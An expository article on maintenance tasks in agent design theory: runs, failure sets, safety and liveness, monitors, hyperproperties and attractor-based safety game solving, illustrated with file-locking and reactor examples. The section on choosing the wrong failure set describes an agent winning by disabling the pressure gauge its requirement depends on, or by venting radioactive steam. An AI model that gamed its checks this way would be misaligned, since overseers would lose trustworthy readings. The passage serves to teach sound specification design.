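# Maintenance tasks: keeping an agent's environment out of failure states, treated as a game

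## Environments, runs and the definition of a maintenance task

A maintenance task requires an agent to keep its environment out of certain states. For example, a nuclear reactor's control system must never let the core melt down, whatever it does with the control rods and coolant. Similarly, a program that shares a file with other programs may have to ensure that the file is never open for reading and writing at once, because a reader could then pick up a half-written record. In both cases, the agent may act as it likes as long as the forbidden states never occur, and the task has no point of completion.

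The term "maintenance task" is used in research on autonomous agents, which are computer systems that choose their own actions to meet objectives set for them. Wooldridge (2000), in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Design Problems*, identified two important classes of task. In an achievement task, an agent has to bring about one of a set of goal states, and in a maintenance task, it has to avoid some set of states. He defined the agent design problem as the question of whether one can construct an agent that will carry out a given task in a given environment. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, trace the study of such problems in this framework back to his paper. Several university courses teach the model from his textbook, *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* (2009), and use its notation.

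### States, actions and runs

The model starts from a finite set E of environment states. The environment is in exactly one state at a time and moves directly from one to the next. Real reactors change continuously, but Payne (2013), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, remarks that people often treat a continuous environment as discrete for simplicity, and the basic theory does so throughout. A second finite set, Ac, contains the actions available to the agent.

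The environment begins in a start state e0. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent chooses again. A run is the resulting sequence of alternating states and actions: e0, α0, e1, α1, e2 and so forth. R is the set of all finite runs. It divides into R^Ac, the runs that end with an action, where the environment has yet to respond, and R^E, the runs that end with a state, where the agent has to choose.

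The state transformer function τ describes how the environment behaves. It takes a run that ends with an action and returns the set of states that may come next, so τ: R^Ac → 2^E, where 2^E is the set of all subsets of E. Only one of these states will occur, and the agent does not know beforehand which. If the set is empty, the run is over. An environment is a triple Env = (E, e0, τ).

The file is a small example. Its state depends only on whether its reading flag is up and whether its writing flag is up, so there are four states: e0 for neither flag, e1 for reading only, e2 for writing only and e3 for both. The state to avoid is e3. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), in *Multiagent Systems*, get a four-state environment in the same way, from whether a room is warm enough and whether Angela Merkel is chancellor.

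Suppose the agent is the program that writes to the file, while another program, outside its control, reads from it. The agent has three actions: *open* puts the writing flag up, *close* takes it down, and *wait* leaves it as it is. At every step the other program may put the reading flag up or down as it pleases. So the action settles one flag and the environment settles the other, which gives these possible next states:

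| Current state | after *open* | after *close* | after *wait* |
|---|---|---|---|
| e0 (neither flag) | e2 or e3 | e0 or e1 | e0 or e1 |
| e1 (reading) | e2 or e3 | e0 or e1 | e0 or e1 |
| e2 (writing) | e2 or e3 | e0 or e1 | e2 or e3 |
| e3 (both flags) | e2 or e3 | e0 or e1 | e2 or e3 |

One possible run is e0, *open*, e2, *close*, e1. Another begins e0, *open*, e3, and has already gone wrong.

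In the table, the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In the general model it can depend on the whole run, which τ takes as its input. Laurence and colleagues give an example with six states in which an agent may not perform the same action twice, so an action that leads to another state the first time has no next state after that. The file's behaviour can also depend on history. Suppose the other program opens the file once, closes it, and never opens it again. After the run e0, *wait*, e1, *wait*, e0, the program has finished with the file, so *open* can lead only to e2. At the start of the run the file was also in e0, but *open* might have led to e3. An agent that looked only at the current state could not tell these two situations apart.

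For this reason, the agent in this model can also use the whole history. An agent is a function Ag: R^E → Ac, which gives an action for every run that ends with a state. The function is deterministic, so the same history always yields the same action. An agent is only this complete rule for choosing actions, with no hardware or beliefs, and in game terms the rule is a strategy. Some agents need very little of the history. For example, a thermostat that turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off otherwise uses only the present state.

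An agent together with an environment is a system, and R(Ag, Env) is the set of runs that the system can produce. A run belongs to this set if it begins at e0, every action is the one that Ag gives for the run up to that point, and every later state is one that τ allows. The set can contain more than one run because the environment is usually nondeterministic, even though the agent is deterministic. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent in an environment if they produce the same set of runs there. Such agents succeed or fail at the same tasks in that environment, however differently they are built.

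### Tasks as a mark on each run

Specifying every step an agent should take leaves no doubt about its behaviour, but Leuştean (2024) points out in *Logic for Multiagent Systems* that such an agent cannot respond properly to circumstances its programmer did not foresee. The usual alternative is to score the outcome and leave the method to the agent. A utility function does this by assigning a number to each state or, better for a long-term view, to each run. In Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent pushes tiles into holes that appear and vanish at random, the utility of a run is the number of holes filled divided by the number that appeared.

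A score of that sort doesn't suit a reactor well. A predicate task specification is instead a function Ψ: R → {0, 1} that marks each run as a success (1) or a failure (0). A task environment is a pair (Env, Ψ) of an environment and such a function. It specifies the world in which the agent acts and the standard by which we judge the agent.

Ψ could be any function from runs to 0 and 1, however contrived. Achievement and maintenance tasks are the two simplest useful kinds, since a single set of states is enough to specify either of them:

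- In an achievement task there is a set G of goal states, a subset of E, and Ψ(r) = 1 if and only if some state of G occurs in the run r.
- In a maintenance task there is a set B of failure states, also a subset of E, and Ψ(r) = 1 if and only if no state of B occurs in r.

The courses call the members of B bad states and write the task as (Env, B). For the file, B = {e3}. For the reactor, B would be large, since a core can melt in many ways. A run fails if the environment ever enters a state in B, no matter how slight the damage is or how soon the environment leaves B.

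Maintenance and achievement tasks can also both be defined with ordinary utilities. Leuştean lists the minimum and the maximum among the ways to score a run from the scores of its states. If every failure state scores 0 and every other state scores 1, the minimum along the run is 1 exactly when the run never enters B. If goal states score 1 and all others score 0, taking the maximum gives an achievement task. A sum or an average would not work for the reactor, because a long stretch of good states could outweigh one meltdown.

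If G and B are the same set, a single run succeeds at avoiding it exactly when it fails to reach it. The same is not true of an agent, because an agent has many possible runs. For example, a file program that opens the file at the first step is guaranteed neither to avoid e3 nor to reach it.

### What it means for an agent to succeed

Ψ judges runs, so something more has to say when an *agent* has succeeded. Write R_Ψ(Ag, Env) for the runs of the agent that satisfy Ψ. Leuştean gives three definitions:

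- On the pessimistic definition the agent succeeds if every one of its possible runs satisfies Ψ, that is, if R_Ψ(Ag, Env) = R(Ag, Env).
- On the optimistic definition it succeeds if at least one run does, so that R_Ψ(Ag, Env) is not empty.
- On the probabilistic definition success is a matter of degree. It is the probability P(Ψ | Ag, Env) that the run satisfies Ψ, which one finds by adding up P(r | Ag, Env) over all the runs r in R_Ψ(Ag, Env).

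If every run ends and has positive probability, pessimistic success means succeeding with probability one, and optimistic success means succeeding with probability above zero.

Two agents for the file show how much the definitions can differ. One always waits, so its runs move between e0 and e1, never reach e3, and all succeed. The other opens the file for writing at the first step, closes it at the second and then waits. It succeeds on the optimistic definition but fails on the pessimistic one, because the other program may start reading while the file is open. Suppose the reading flag is up with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of the other steps. Then this agent avoids e3 with probability 0.9. If it held the file open for ten steps, the probability would be 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and for a hundred steps it would be less than 3 in 100,000.

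The pessimistic definition is the usual choice for avoidance tasks because the optimistic one is too weak. Almost any reactor controller would satisfy the optimistic definition, which requires only that the core not melt in at least one possible history, and nobody would accept a controller on that basis. The optimistic definition is useful for achievement tasks, since a search that might find something can be worth making. *Optimistic and Disjunctive Agent Design Problems* (Wooldridge and Dunne, 2000) studies agents that have at least some chance of bringing about a goal state.

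A probabilistic standard is a more serious alternative to requiring success on every run, and for many real systems it is the only standard that anyone can meet. But it needs information that the model does not contain. The function τ lists the states that may follow but not how likely each one is, so Nebel and colleagues have to add probabilities before they can write the formula down. A modest risk at each step also accumulates when the task has no end. Requiring success on every run needs no probabilities, and the guarantee does not weaken over time.

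However, a single bad run disqualifies an agent, no matter how unlikely that run is, and if τ includes enough unlikely possibilities, no agent succeeds. The guarantee also depends on τ being complete. If the engineers who listed the possible next states left out a valve that can stick, an agent may succeed on every run in the model and still fail to keep the real reactor safe.

Success on every run is what makes it natural to read a maintenance task as a game. The agent moves by choosing an action, and the environment, in the role of opponent, replies with one of the states that τ permits and tries to force the agent into B. The agent wins if it avoids every state of B. No reactor wants to melt down, and the hostile opponent is only a vivid way of saying "for every possible response": an agent that holds out against the worst choice of next states holds out against any other choice as well.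 Such an agent is a winning strategy. In the file game, always waiting is a winning strategy, while an agent that opens the file in e0 allows its opponent to win at once. (Always waiting also means that nothing is ever written, and a pure maintenance task does not object to that.)

The design problem is now to decide whether a winning strategy exists for (Env, B). The lecture slides *Intelligent Agents*, which accompany Wooldridge's textbook, go further and describe agent synthesis, in which a program tries to find such a strategy. The program takes a task environment as input and returns either an agent or a report that it found none. It is sound if every agent it returns succeeds, and complete if it returns an agent whenever a successful one exists. Soundness matters more for a reactor, because an unsound program may return an agent that causes a meltdown, while an incomplete one may return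 no agent for a plant that could have been run safely.

### Runs that never end

The courses' convention that R(Ag, Env) contains only terminated runs fits maintenance tasks badly. *Intelligent Agents*, Payne, and Nebel and colleagues all assume it. So does Leuştean, who nevertheless opens by describing the interaction of agent and environment as "usually an ongoing, non-terminating one". A maintenance task requires that the environment never enter a failure state, and "never" surely concerns ongoing interactions.

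Taken literally, the convention gives odd results. No entry in the table for the file is empty, so a program that keeps acting has no terminated runs. The requirement that all its terminated runs satisfy Ψ is then trivially met, so a program that opened the file at the first step and held it open forever would count as a success on the pessimistic definition.

Agents that can stop have an opposite loophole. Leuştean's set of actions includes a special action, *null*, which means that nothing will be done, and a run also counts as terminated when the agent chooses it. If choosing *null* really ends the run, an agent can win any maintenance task that doesn't start in a failure state by choosing *null* immediately.

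Laurence and colleagues guard against this by letting an agent signal that it has finished only when the environment allows no further step. In one of their proofs, an agent on a maintenance task could also have ended the run without failing by picking an action that the environment does not permit, so they made every such action lead straight to the failure state.

They deal with endless runs by setting a limit. An agent has to satisfy the task on all runs of a fixed number of actions, and on any that end sooner. Unless they state otherwise, the limit is the number of states times the number of actions, which for the file is 4 × 3 = 12. Where the next state depends only on the current state and the action, the limit doesn't change whether a task can be done, because if some agent can be sure of avoiding B for that long, then some agent can avoid it for ever. In a history-dependent environment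 the limit matters, since the other program might leave the file alone for twelve steps and open it at the thirteenth.

The cleaner repair is to allow infinite runs and require that they, too, contain no state of B. Any failure state in an infinite run occurs at some finite step, so the run up to that step already contains it. An agent therefore wins a maintenance task exactly when no finite run it can produce, ended or not, contains a state of B. In an achievement task, we can tell from a finite beginning of a run that it has reached its goal, but while the run can continue, we may not be able to tell from any finite beginning that it never will.

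## Which requirements can be written as a set of failure states

A failure set is a set of states, but people usually state their requirements in sentences. Some are easy to translate, such as "the core never melts", which becomes the set of all states in which the core has melted. It is less clear whether any set of states can express requirements that mention an order of events, a deadline, a probability or a comparison between runs. Computer scientists answered most of this question while looking for ways to prove programs correct.

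### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two types of program property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. He was generalising Robert Floyd's work on programs that finish. Floyd had proved partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and termination (it does stop), but, as Lamport later recalled, few multiprocess programs were meant to stop. The better-known wording, that "something bad never happens" and something good eventually does, appears in Owicki and Lamport (1982). They explain safety as never entering an unacceptable state, which is almost the definition of a maintenance task.

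The exact definition of safety is broader than that. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is any set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set, and an agent must meet the same condition to succeed under the pessimistic definition.

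A property P is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to any sequence in P. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call such a beginning a bad prefix. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, require that the bad thing be observable in finite time and that nothing later can remedy it. The bad thing need not be a bad state. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a property that contains only the sequences 000… and 111…. Every other sequence switches between 0 and 1 at some point, and no continuation after the switch can satisfy the property, although neither 0 nor 1 is forbidden in itself.

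A property P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some infinite continuation in P, so P can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far. Satisfying P may require infinitely many events, as when a process must keep making progress forever. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two kinds of property by whether an observer can detect a violation from a finite part of a run, which is always possible for a safety property and never possible for a liveness property.

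Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the conjunction of one of each. For example, "the valve stays shut until the pressure falls, and the pressure does fall" combines the safety property "the valve does not open before the pressure has fallen" with the liveness property "the pressure eventually falls".

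They used topology for the proof, but an elementary version is short. Given a property P, let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued to a run in P. S is a safety property, and it is the strictest one that P implies. Let L contain all the runs in P and all the runs outside S. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

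S is the part of the requirement that a failure set might express. An agent that satisfies P on every run also satisfies S on every run, but the reverse doesn't hold. If the pressure never falls, an agent that keeps the valve shut forever satisfies S but fails P.

S is useful because it is the strictest safety property that P implies, so any finite evidence that P is violated also shows that S is violated. The theorem alone is less informative than it may seem, because Alpern and Schneider also showed that, if there are at least two states, every property is the conjunction of two *liveness* properties, which no finite observation can refute. For example, if a and b are different states, "the core never melts" is equivalent to the conjunction of "the core never melts, or the plant ends up in state a forever" and "the core never melts, or the plant ends up in state b forever".

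### From invariants to monitors

The simplest safety property is an invariant, a condition on single states that must hold at every step. Every failure set B defines the invariant that the current state is outside B, and every invariant defines a failure set, the states where its condition is false. The rule that two flags must never be up together is an invariant, as is the rule in *An introduction to model checking* (2008) that a lift never leaves the range of legal floors. By contrast, the rule that the lift eventually serves every request is a liveness property.

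Lamport's example is a buffer with room for b messages. One process puts messages in, another takes them out, and the number n of messages in the buffer must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. To prove this without listing the runs, he checks that a suitable condition holds at the start and that no step can make it false.

Other safety properties concern the order of events. For example, a first-come-first-served queue must not serve a request while an earlier one is still waiting. Gumm's *Another Glance at the Alpern–Schneider Characterization of Safety and Liveness* characterises the safety properties of one type of system by forbidden *pairs* of successive states. A reactor might have a rule that its control rods may be fully in or fully out, but must not go from one to the other in a single step. No set of rod positions can express that rule, but a failure set can if the state also includes the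 previous position.

The general method is to add a monitor, a component that follows the run and records whatever the requirement depends on. A monitor has a set M of states, a start state m0 and an update rule δ. The rule takes the monitor's current state m, the agent's action α and the environment's new state e′, and gives the monitor's next state δ(m, α, e′). The states of the extended environment are pairs (e, m). If α can take the environment from e to e′, it can take the pair (e, m) to (e′, δ(m, α, e′)). The designer marks some monitor states as failures, and the new failure set is the set of all pairs that contain one of them.

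Suppose the requirement is "never write to the file once it is sealed". At each step, the agent can *write* or *wait*, and a supervisor may seal the file. The environment's state shows only whether a seal arrived in the latest step. It is s if one did and n if not. Either state can follow any action, and the run starts in n.

No failure set drawn from these two states can express the rule. The agent keeps the rule in the run n, *wait*, s, *wait*, n and breaks it in the run n, *wait*, s, *write*, n. Both runs pass through the same states, so any failure set that rules out one also rules out the other.

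What the state lacks is whether a seal has ever arrived and whether the agent has written since. A monitor with three states can record this. It starts in *open* and changes as follows:

| Monitor state | *write*, then n | *write*, then s | *wait*, then n | *wait*, then s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *open* | *open* | *sealed* | *open* | *sealed* |
| *sealed* | *broken* | *broken* | *sealed* | *sealed* |
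| *broken* | *broken* | *broken* | *broken* | *broken* |

The failure set is now {(n, *broken*), (s, *broken*)}. The run with the forbidden write passes through (n, *open*), (s, *sealed*) and (n, *broken*), so it fails. The other run ends in (n, *sealed*) and is still acceptable. An agent wins if it writes only while the monitor is in *open*.

The monitor does not affect the environment, and every run of the original environment corresponds to exactly one run of the extended one. An agent can therefore satisfy the original requirement exactly when it can win the new maintenance task. The agent doesn't need to see the monitor, because it can work out the monitor's state from the history.

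The sentence doesn't specify which event comes first when the agent writes in the same step in which the seal arrives. In the table, the write comes first. If the seal came first, the entry in the top row under "*write*, then s" would have to be *broken*. Then only an agent that never writes could be sure of winning, since a seal might arrive at any step.

Monitors of this sort are common. In his buffer proof, Lamport added two fictitious variables that count the messages sent and received. The program doesn't use them, but they let him define n. In computer security, Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, introduced automata to specify the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. According to Basin (2012), Schneider found that only safety properties can be enforced this way, and that these include rules that grant or refuse access based on past actions.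 The rule about the seal has the same form as one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, which forbids a system from writing to the network after it has read from a file.

A monitor with infinitely many states could store the whole run, so every safety property could be written as a set of failure states. The basic model allows only finitely many states, so the monitor must be able to detect violations from a bounded record of the run. "Every message received was previously sent" may not meet this condition, because there may be no limit on the number of messages in transit. A fixed-size buffer would limit that number.

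A requirement on single runs can be written as a failure set, even with the help of a monitor, only if it is a safety property. This is because a run that enters a failure state does so at some finite step, so it has a bad prefix.

### What the translation costs

Engineers often write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". The rule about the seal becomes G(seal → X G ¬write), which means that whenever a seal arrives, no write occurs from the next step on.

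Monitoring a short safety formula can require a very large automaton. Kupferman and Vardi studied automata that recognise all the bad prefixes of a safety formula. For a formula of length n, such an automaton needs at most 2^(2^(cn)) states for some constant c, and some formulas require at least 2^(2^(d√n)) states for another constant d. One exponential comes from the usual translation of the formula into an automaton, and the other from tracking all the states that this translated automaton might be in.

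The formulas behind the lower bound can be understood as requiring that, when the first request for a new access code arrives, the next n bits form a code that has not appeared before. The length of the formula grows only with n², but a monitor has to record which of the 2^n possible codes have already appeared, and there are 2^(2^n) possible sets of them. That is about 4.3 billion sets for five-bit codes and a 309-digit number for ten-bit codes.

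Kupferman and Vardi also found a way to avoid the second exponential when checking a finished system. They use an automaton that may miss some bad prefixes but detects at least one in every run that violates the formula. For formulas that people naturally write, this automaton is no harder to build than the one engineers would use for an arbitrary LTL formula.

This reduction in size doesn't carry over directly to the design of an agent. The smaller automaton can be in several states after the same run, and it detects a violation if any of its possible paths leads to acceptance. The monitor in a maintenance task must be in exactly one state after each run. In the code example, such a monitor cannot be small. If two histories differ in which codes were used, some next code is a violation after one history and allowed after the other, so the monitor must be in a different state after each.

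These are worst cases. The rule about the seal needs only three monitor states and is easy to recognise as a safety formula. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete, so no fast method is known. But Kupferman and Vardi cite a simple sufficient condition: a formula is safe if its only temporal operators are G and X and "not" applies only to basic statements. The seal formula meets this condition when rewritten as G(¬seal ∨ X G ¬write).

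### Deadlines, probabilities and secrets

The requirement "the reactor restarts eventually" cannot be written as a set of failure states. However long the reactor has been shut down, it may still restart later, so no finite run is a bad prefix. This is a liveness property, and adding a monitor doesn't help because the monitor could never correctly record a failure at any point in the run.

A failure set B can still enforce part of a requirement that a reactor eventually restart. Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness covers every conceivable continuation, including those that the environment rules out. If a reactor with a cracked vessel can never run again, the designer can put the cracked states into B. An agent that avoids them keeps a restart possible, though it may postpone the restart forever.

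"The reactor restarts within ten steps of a shutdown" is a safety property. A monitor for it needs one state for normal running, ten states to count from 0 to 9 steps since the shutdown, and one failure state, which it enters if the reactor is still down after the tenth step. That makes twelve states, or N + 2 for a deadline of N steps. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a time limit has many characteristics of safety, even though an eventual response is a standard case of liveness. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, study a logic that can express both invariants and responses within a time limit.

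The deadline works only if the agent cannot end the run early or stop the clock the monitor uses. It is also easier to detect a missed deadline than to prevent one, because a mechanism that can only block actions cannot make a reactor start, although it can stop a forbidden write.

"Meltdown has probability below one in a million" is different, because no single run satisfies or violates it. The requirement concerns how likely runs with a meltdown are, so it fits naturally in the definition of success. B still contains the meltdown states, and in Leuştean's probabilistic definition the agent must succeed with probability above 0.999999. Finite testing cannot show with certainty whether the requirement is met. Even if the true probability were exactly one in a million, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no meltdown in three million independent runs.

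If the designer knows the risk of each action, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule. It adds up the risks the agent takes during a run and enters a failure state when the total reaches one in a million. If each risky action carries a chance of one in a hundred million, the agent may take 99 of them. If the total stays below the limit on every run, so does the overall probability of meltdown. Unlike the original requirement, this rule doesn't let the agent take more risk on a few rare runs and compensate by taking less on the others. The agent also needs a risk-free action available once it has used up its allowance.

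To check the requirement "no secret leaks", we have to compare runs. One strict version, called noninterference, requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe, so whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. A property is a set of runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's runs is one of those sets.

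A published example shows why some requirements cannot be written as a set of failure states. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which of the three it does. It satisfies the policy that the *possible* outputs do not depend on the secret, since 0 and 1 are always both possible. If we remove every run in which the output differs from the secret, the new system violates the policy, although all of its runs were also runs of the old system. This cannot happen with a set of failure states, because if all the runs of a system avoid those states, so do the runs that remain after we remove some.

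*A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) points out that the usual temporal logics have the same limitation, because their formulas refer to one run at a time. HyperLTL, which Finkbeiner surveys in *Temporal Hyperproperties*, extends LTL so that a formula can refer to several runs at once.

Some secrecy requirements can still be written as failure sets, using pairs of states. Suppose we require that any two runs that look the same to the public at the start continue to look the same. Two finite beginnings are enough to expose a violation. Clarkson and Schneider define a k-safety hyperproperty as one for which k finite beginnings are always enough, and they prove that it is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. Here k is 2, so each state is a pair of system states, and the failure set contains the pairs in which the public views differ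 after an identical start. A system with 1,000 states has a million pairs.

This method excludes systems whose public behaviour varies for harmless reasons, such as the order in which a scheduler runs its tasks. It also suits checking a finished agent better than designing a new one, because a strategy for the game on pairs could look at both copies and choose its actions so that they match, whereas a real agent sees only the run it is in.

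### Choosing the wrong set

Even when a requirement is a safety property, the designer may write down the wrong failure set. The theory does not rule this out. Alpern and Schneider remark that "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts, and their definition accepts any bad thing that happens at an identifiable point. The model of the environment may also contain errors, but the failure set can be wrong even if the model is perfect.

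The set of failure states, B, may leave out some harm. Suppose B contains only meltdowns, and the agent can cool the core by venting radioactive steam. An agent that prevents meltdowns by venting at every step wins, just as one that prevents them without venting does. A program that searches for winning strategies may return either strategy.

One remedy is to examine the strategies such a program finds for runs that people object to, and add the states responsible to the failure set. Each addition can only remove winning strategies, so earlier corrections stay in force. But reviewers will catch only the harm they recognise, and only if the model represents it. If neither the states nor the actions show whether steam has escaped, no failure set can forbid its escape and no monitor can record it.

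Another remedy is to list the permitted states and treat all others as failures, so that a state nobody thought about is forbidden by default. This fits Lamport's later description of safety as what a program is *allowed* to do. Listing permitted states helps only with states that the model can tell apart, and it makes forbidding acceptable states by mistake more likely.

If the set of failure states is too large, the agent has no winning strategy. Suppose the designer forbids any core temperature above 300 °C, but a pump failure can at any time push the temperature to 310 °C for one step before the backup starts. The environment can always force a failure, and the designer learns only that the task is impossible.

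If no strategy wins, the designer can remove states from B until one does. This is quick if the designer can order the candidate sets so that each is contained in the next. A strategy that wins against one set also wins against every smaller set in the order, so the designer can use binary search, which needs about ten tests for a thousand candidates. Often there is no such order. For example, an agent may be able to prevent a flood or a power cut but not both, and then somebody has to decide which to permit.

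Once 310 °C is removed from B, the agent may keep the core at that temperature forever. A monitor can restrict this by counting the steps above 300 °C and marking a failure at the fourth, for example. Someone has to judge where to set that limit too, and if the pump can fail any number of times, the environment can push the count past any fixed limit. The designer would then need a different kind of requirement, such as one that the temperature return to normal soon after each breach.

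The third mistake is to define the set on an instrument. Suppose the designer wants to keep the pressure below a limit and writes "the gauge never reads above the limit". Suppose also that the agent can disable the gauge, which then reads zero. The table compares this failure set with two alternatives:

| Pressure | Gauge | Reading | In B by reading? | In B by pressure? | In B by pressure or disabled gauge? |
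|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | working | normal | no | no | no |
| too high | working | above limit | yes | yes | yes |
| safe | disabled | zero | no | no | yes |
| too high | disabled | zero | no | yes | yes |

If B depends on the gauge reading, an agent that starts at a safe pressure can win by disabling the gauge in its first step, provided that the pressure cannot exceed the limit during that step. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. If the relief valve is too weak to control the pressure, disabling the gauge may be the only way to win. In that case, a complete synthesis program, which always finds a winning strategy if one exists, would have to return a strategy that disables the gauge.

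Defining B by the pressure itself removes this solution from the model and gives the agent a reason to keep the gauge working. Leuştean describes perception as a function *see* from environment states to percepts, and the agent cannot tell apart two states that give the same percept. With the gauge disabled, safe and excessive pressure look the same, so an agent that has to react to rising pressure could not tell when to do so.

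The difficulty returns in the real plant, where people also learn the pressure from instruments. They can prove in the model that an agent keeps the pressure down, but they cannot directly check whether the plant has entered B during operation. Leuştean notes that an agent's database may record a valve as open when it is closed, because a sensor is faulty or the data is out of date. A monitor that relies on the same sensor would make the same error.

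The designer can instead count a disabled gauge as a failure, as in the last column. This works for the forms of interference that the model includes, but an agent might also block the pipe to the gauge, and the designer would have to think of that separately. Gauges also break by themselves. If the environment can disable the gauge, it can force a failure, so the set is now too large. A monitor can avoid this by recording what disabled the gauge and marking a failure only if it was the agent. An accidental breakdown then doesn't count as a failure, but it still leaves the agent without a pressure reading.

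A second gauge helps with accidents if the designer also treats a disagreement between the two readings as a failure. It helps less against an agent that can reach both gauges, because the agent can disable both, and they will then both read zero.

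## The avoidance game and how a winning strategy is found

Once the failure set B is fixed, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent picks an action, the environment picks any permitted next state, and the agent loses if that state is ever in B. The game is easiest to solve when there are finitely many states and the permitted next states depend only on the current state and the action. We can then write τ(e, α) for the set of states that may follow action α in state e. Much of the literature draws such games as graphs and calls the agent Eve and the environment Adam.

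Consider a simplified reactor with six heat levels, from 0 to 5, where level 5 is a meltdown, so B = {5}. The agent has two actions. *Run* raises the level by 1 or 2, though never above 5. *Cool* works at low levels, but at high levels the heat outpaces the pumps. The environment chooses wherever the table gives two possible next levels:

| Current level | after *run* | after *cool* |
|---|---|---|
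| 0 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |

### Why one step of foresight is not enough

An agent can still be forced into a meltdown if it only refuses actions that could cause one at the next step, when another action is available. This strategy lets the agent run at level 0, and the environment can respond with level 2. The agent may then run again, because the possible results, levels 3 and 4, are not meltdowns. If the environment responds with level 4, both actions lead to level 5, which is a meltdown.

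The mistake was to run at level 2, when a meltdown was two steps away. An agent that looked two steps ahead would not run there, but it might still run at level 1, where the meltdown is three steps away. Running at level 1 can raise the heat to level 3, cooling from there can lead to level 4, and the next step brings the meltdown.

Looking three steps ahead is enough for this reactor, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every environment. If a conveyor belt has a hundred positions, the last inside a furnace, and no way to get off, an agent that steps onto the first position has already lost, although it will not reach the furnace for another ninety-nine steps.

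### Working backwards from the failure states

The standard algorithm avoids the question of how far to look ahead by starting from the failures. It builds up a set of states from which the environment can force a failure. At first this set is just B. In each round, the algorithm adds every state in which each of the agent's actions lets the environment move into the set built so far. It stops when a round adds nothing. In symbols:

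A₀ = B

Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ {e ∈ E : τ(e, α) ∩ Aᵢ ≠ ∅ for every α ∈ Ac}

The final set, A, contains the lost states and is usually called the environment's *attractor* of B. The remaining states form the winning region, W = E \ A. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains what the rounds mean: a state belongs to Aᵢ if the opponent can force a visit to a bad state within i steps.

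For the reactor, the algorithm starts with {5}. In the first round it adds level 4, where both actions lead to 5. It does not yet add level 3, because cooling there leads to 3 or 4, and neither is in the set. In the second round the set is {4, 5}, and both actions at level 3 can now lead into it, so the set grows to {3, 4, 5}. In the third round, cooling is still safe at levels 0, 1 and 2, so the algorithm adds nothing, and the winning region is {0, 1, 2}.

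Level 3 is lost because the agent cannot guarantee that the reactor will survive there, although the heat may stay at level 3 forever if the agent keeps cooling.

The file from the first example is simpler. Its only failure state is e3, in which both flags are up. In every other state the agent can close the file, which leads to e0 or e1, so the first round adds no states. The winning region is everything outside B, and the agent needs to look only one step ahead to stay in it.

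An equivalent method works from the opposite end. It starts with all the states and removes those in which the agent cannot stay safe. For any set X of states, define

Safe(X) = {e ∈ E \ B : τ(e, α) ⊆ X for some α ∈ Ac}

This is the set of non-failure states from which the agent can make sure that the next state is in X. The winning region is the greatest fixed point of this operator, the largest set X for which Safe(X) = X. Logicians write it as

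W = νX. Safe(X)

where ν stands for "greatest fixed point". Applying Safe repeatedly to the reactor's full set of levels gives {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, then {0, 1, 2, 3}, then {0, 1, 2}, and then {0, 1, 2} again. These are the complements of the sets that the first method built.

The winning region must be the greatest fixed point because a smaller one leaves out states from which the agent can win. The reactor has four fixed points: the empty set, {0}, {0, 1} and {0, 1, 2}. An agent can stay in {0} by cooling forever, and it can also stay in {0, 1}, but a designer who chose either set as the winning region would wrongly treat state 2 as losing.

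An action with no possible next state is safe under both formulas, since the run ends without a failure. If stopping should not count as success, the designer can make such actions lead to a failure state, as Laurence and colleagues did.

### The cost of the computation

A direct implementation rechecks every transition in each round. With n states and m transitions there may be up to n rounds, so the time can grow with n × m. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the usual way to avoid this repetition, which is to keep counters.

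For each state, the algorithm keeps a count of the actions that it has not yet ruled out. Whenever a state becomes lost, the algorithm goes through the transitions that lead into it. Each of these transitions belongs to some action in some earlier state. If that action is still in the count, the algorithm rules it out and lowers the count by one. A state whose count reaches zero is lost too, and the algorithm deals with it in the same way. In the reactor, every level below 5 starts with a count of two:

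| Newly lost level | Actions ruled out | Level left with no action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | *run* at 3, *run* at 4, *cool* at 4 | 4 |
| 4 | *run* at 2, *cool* at 3 | 3 |
| 3 | *run* at 1 | none |

The algorithm follows nine of the reactor's 17 transitions backwards. In any game, it follows each transition at most once, so its running time is linear in the number of transitions, or O(m). *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) and *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) give the same bound for computing attractors.

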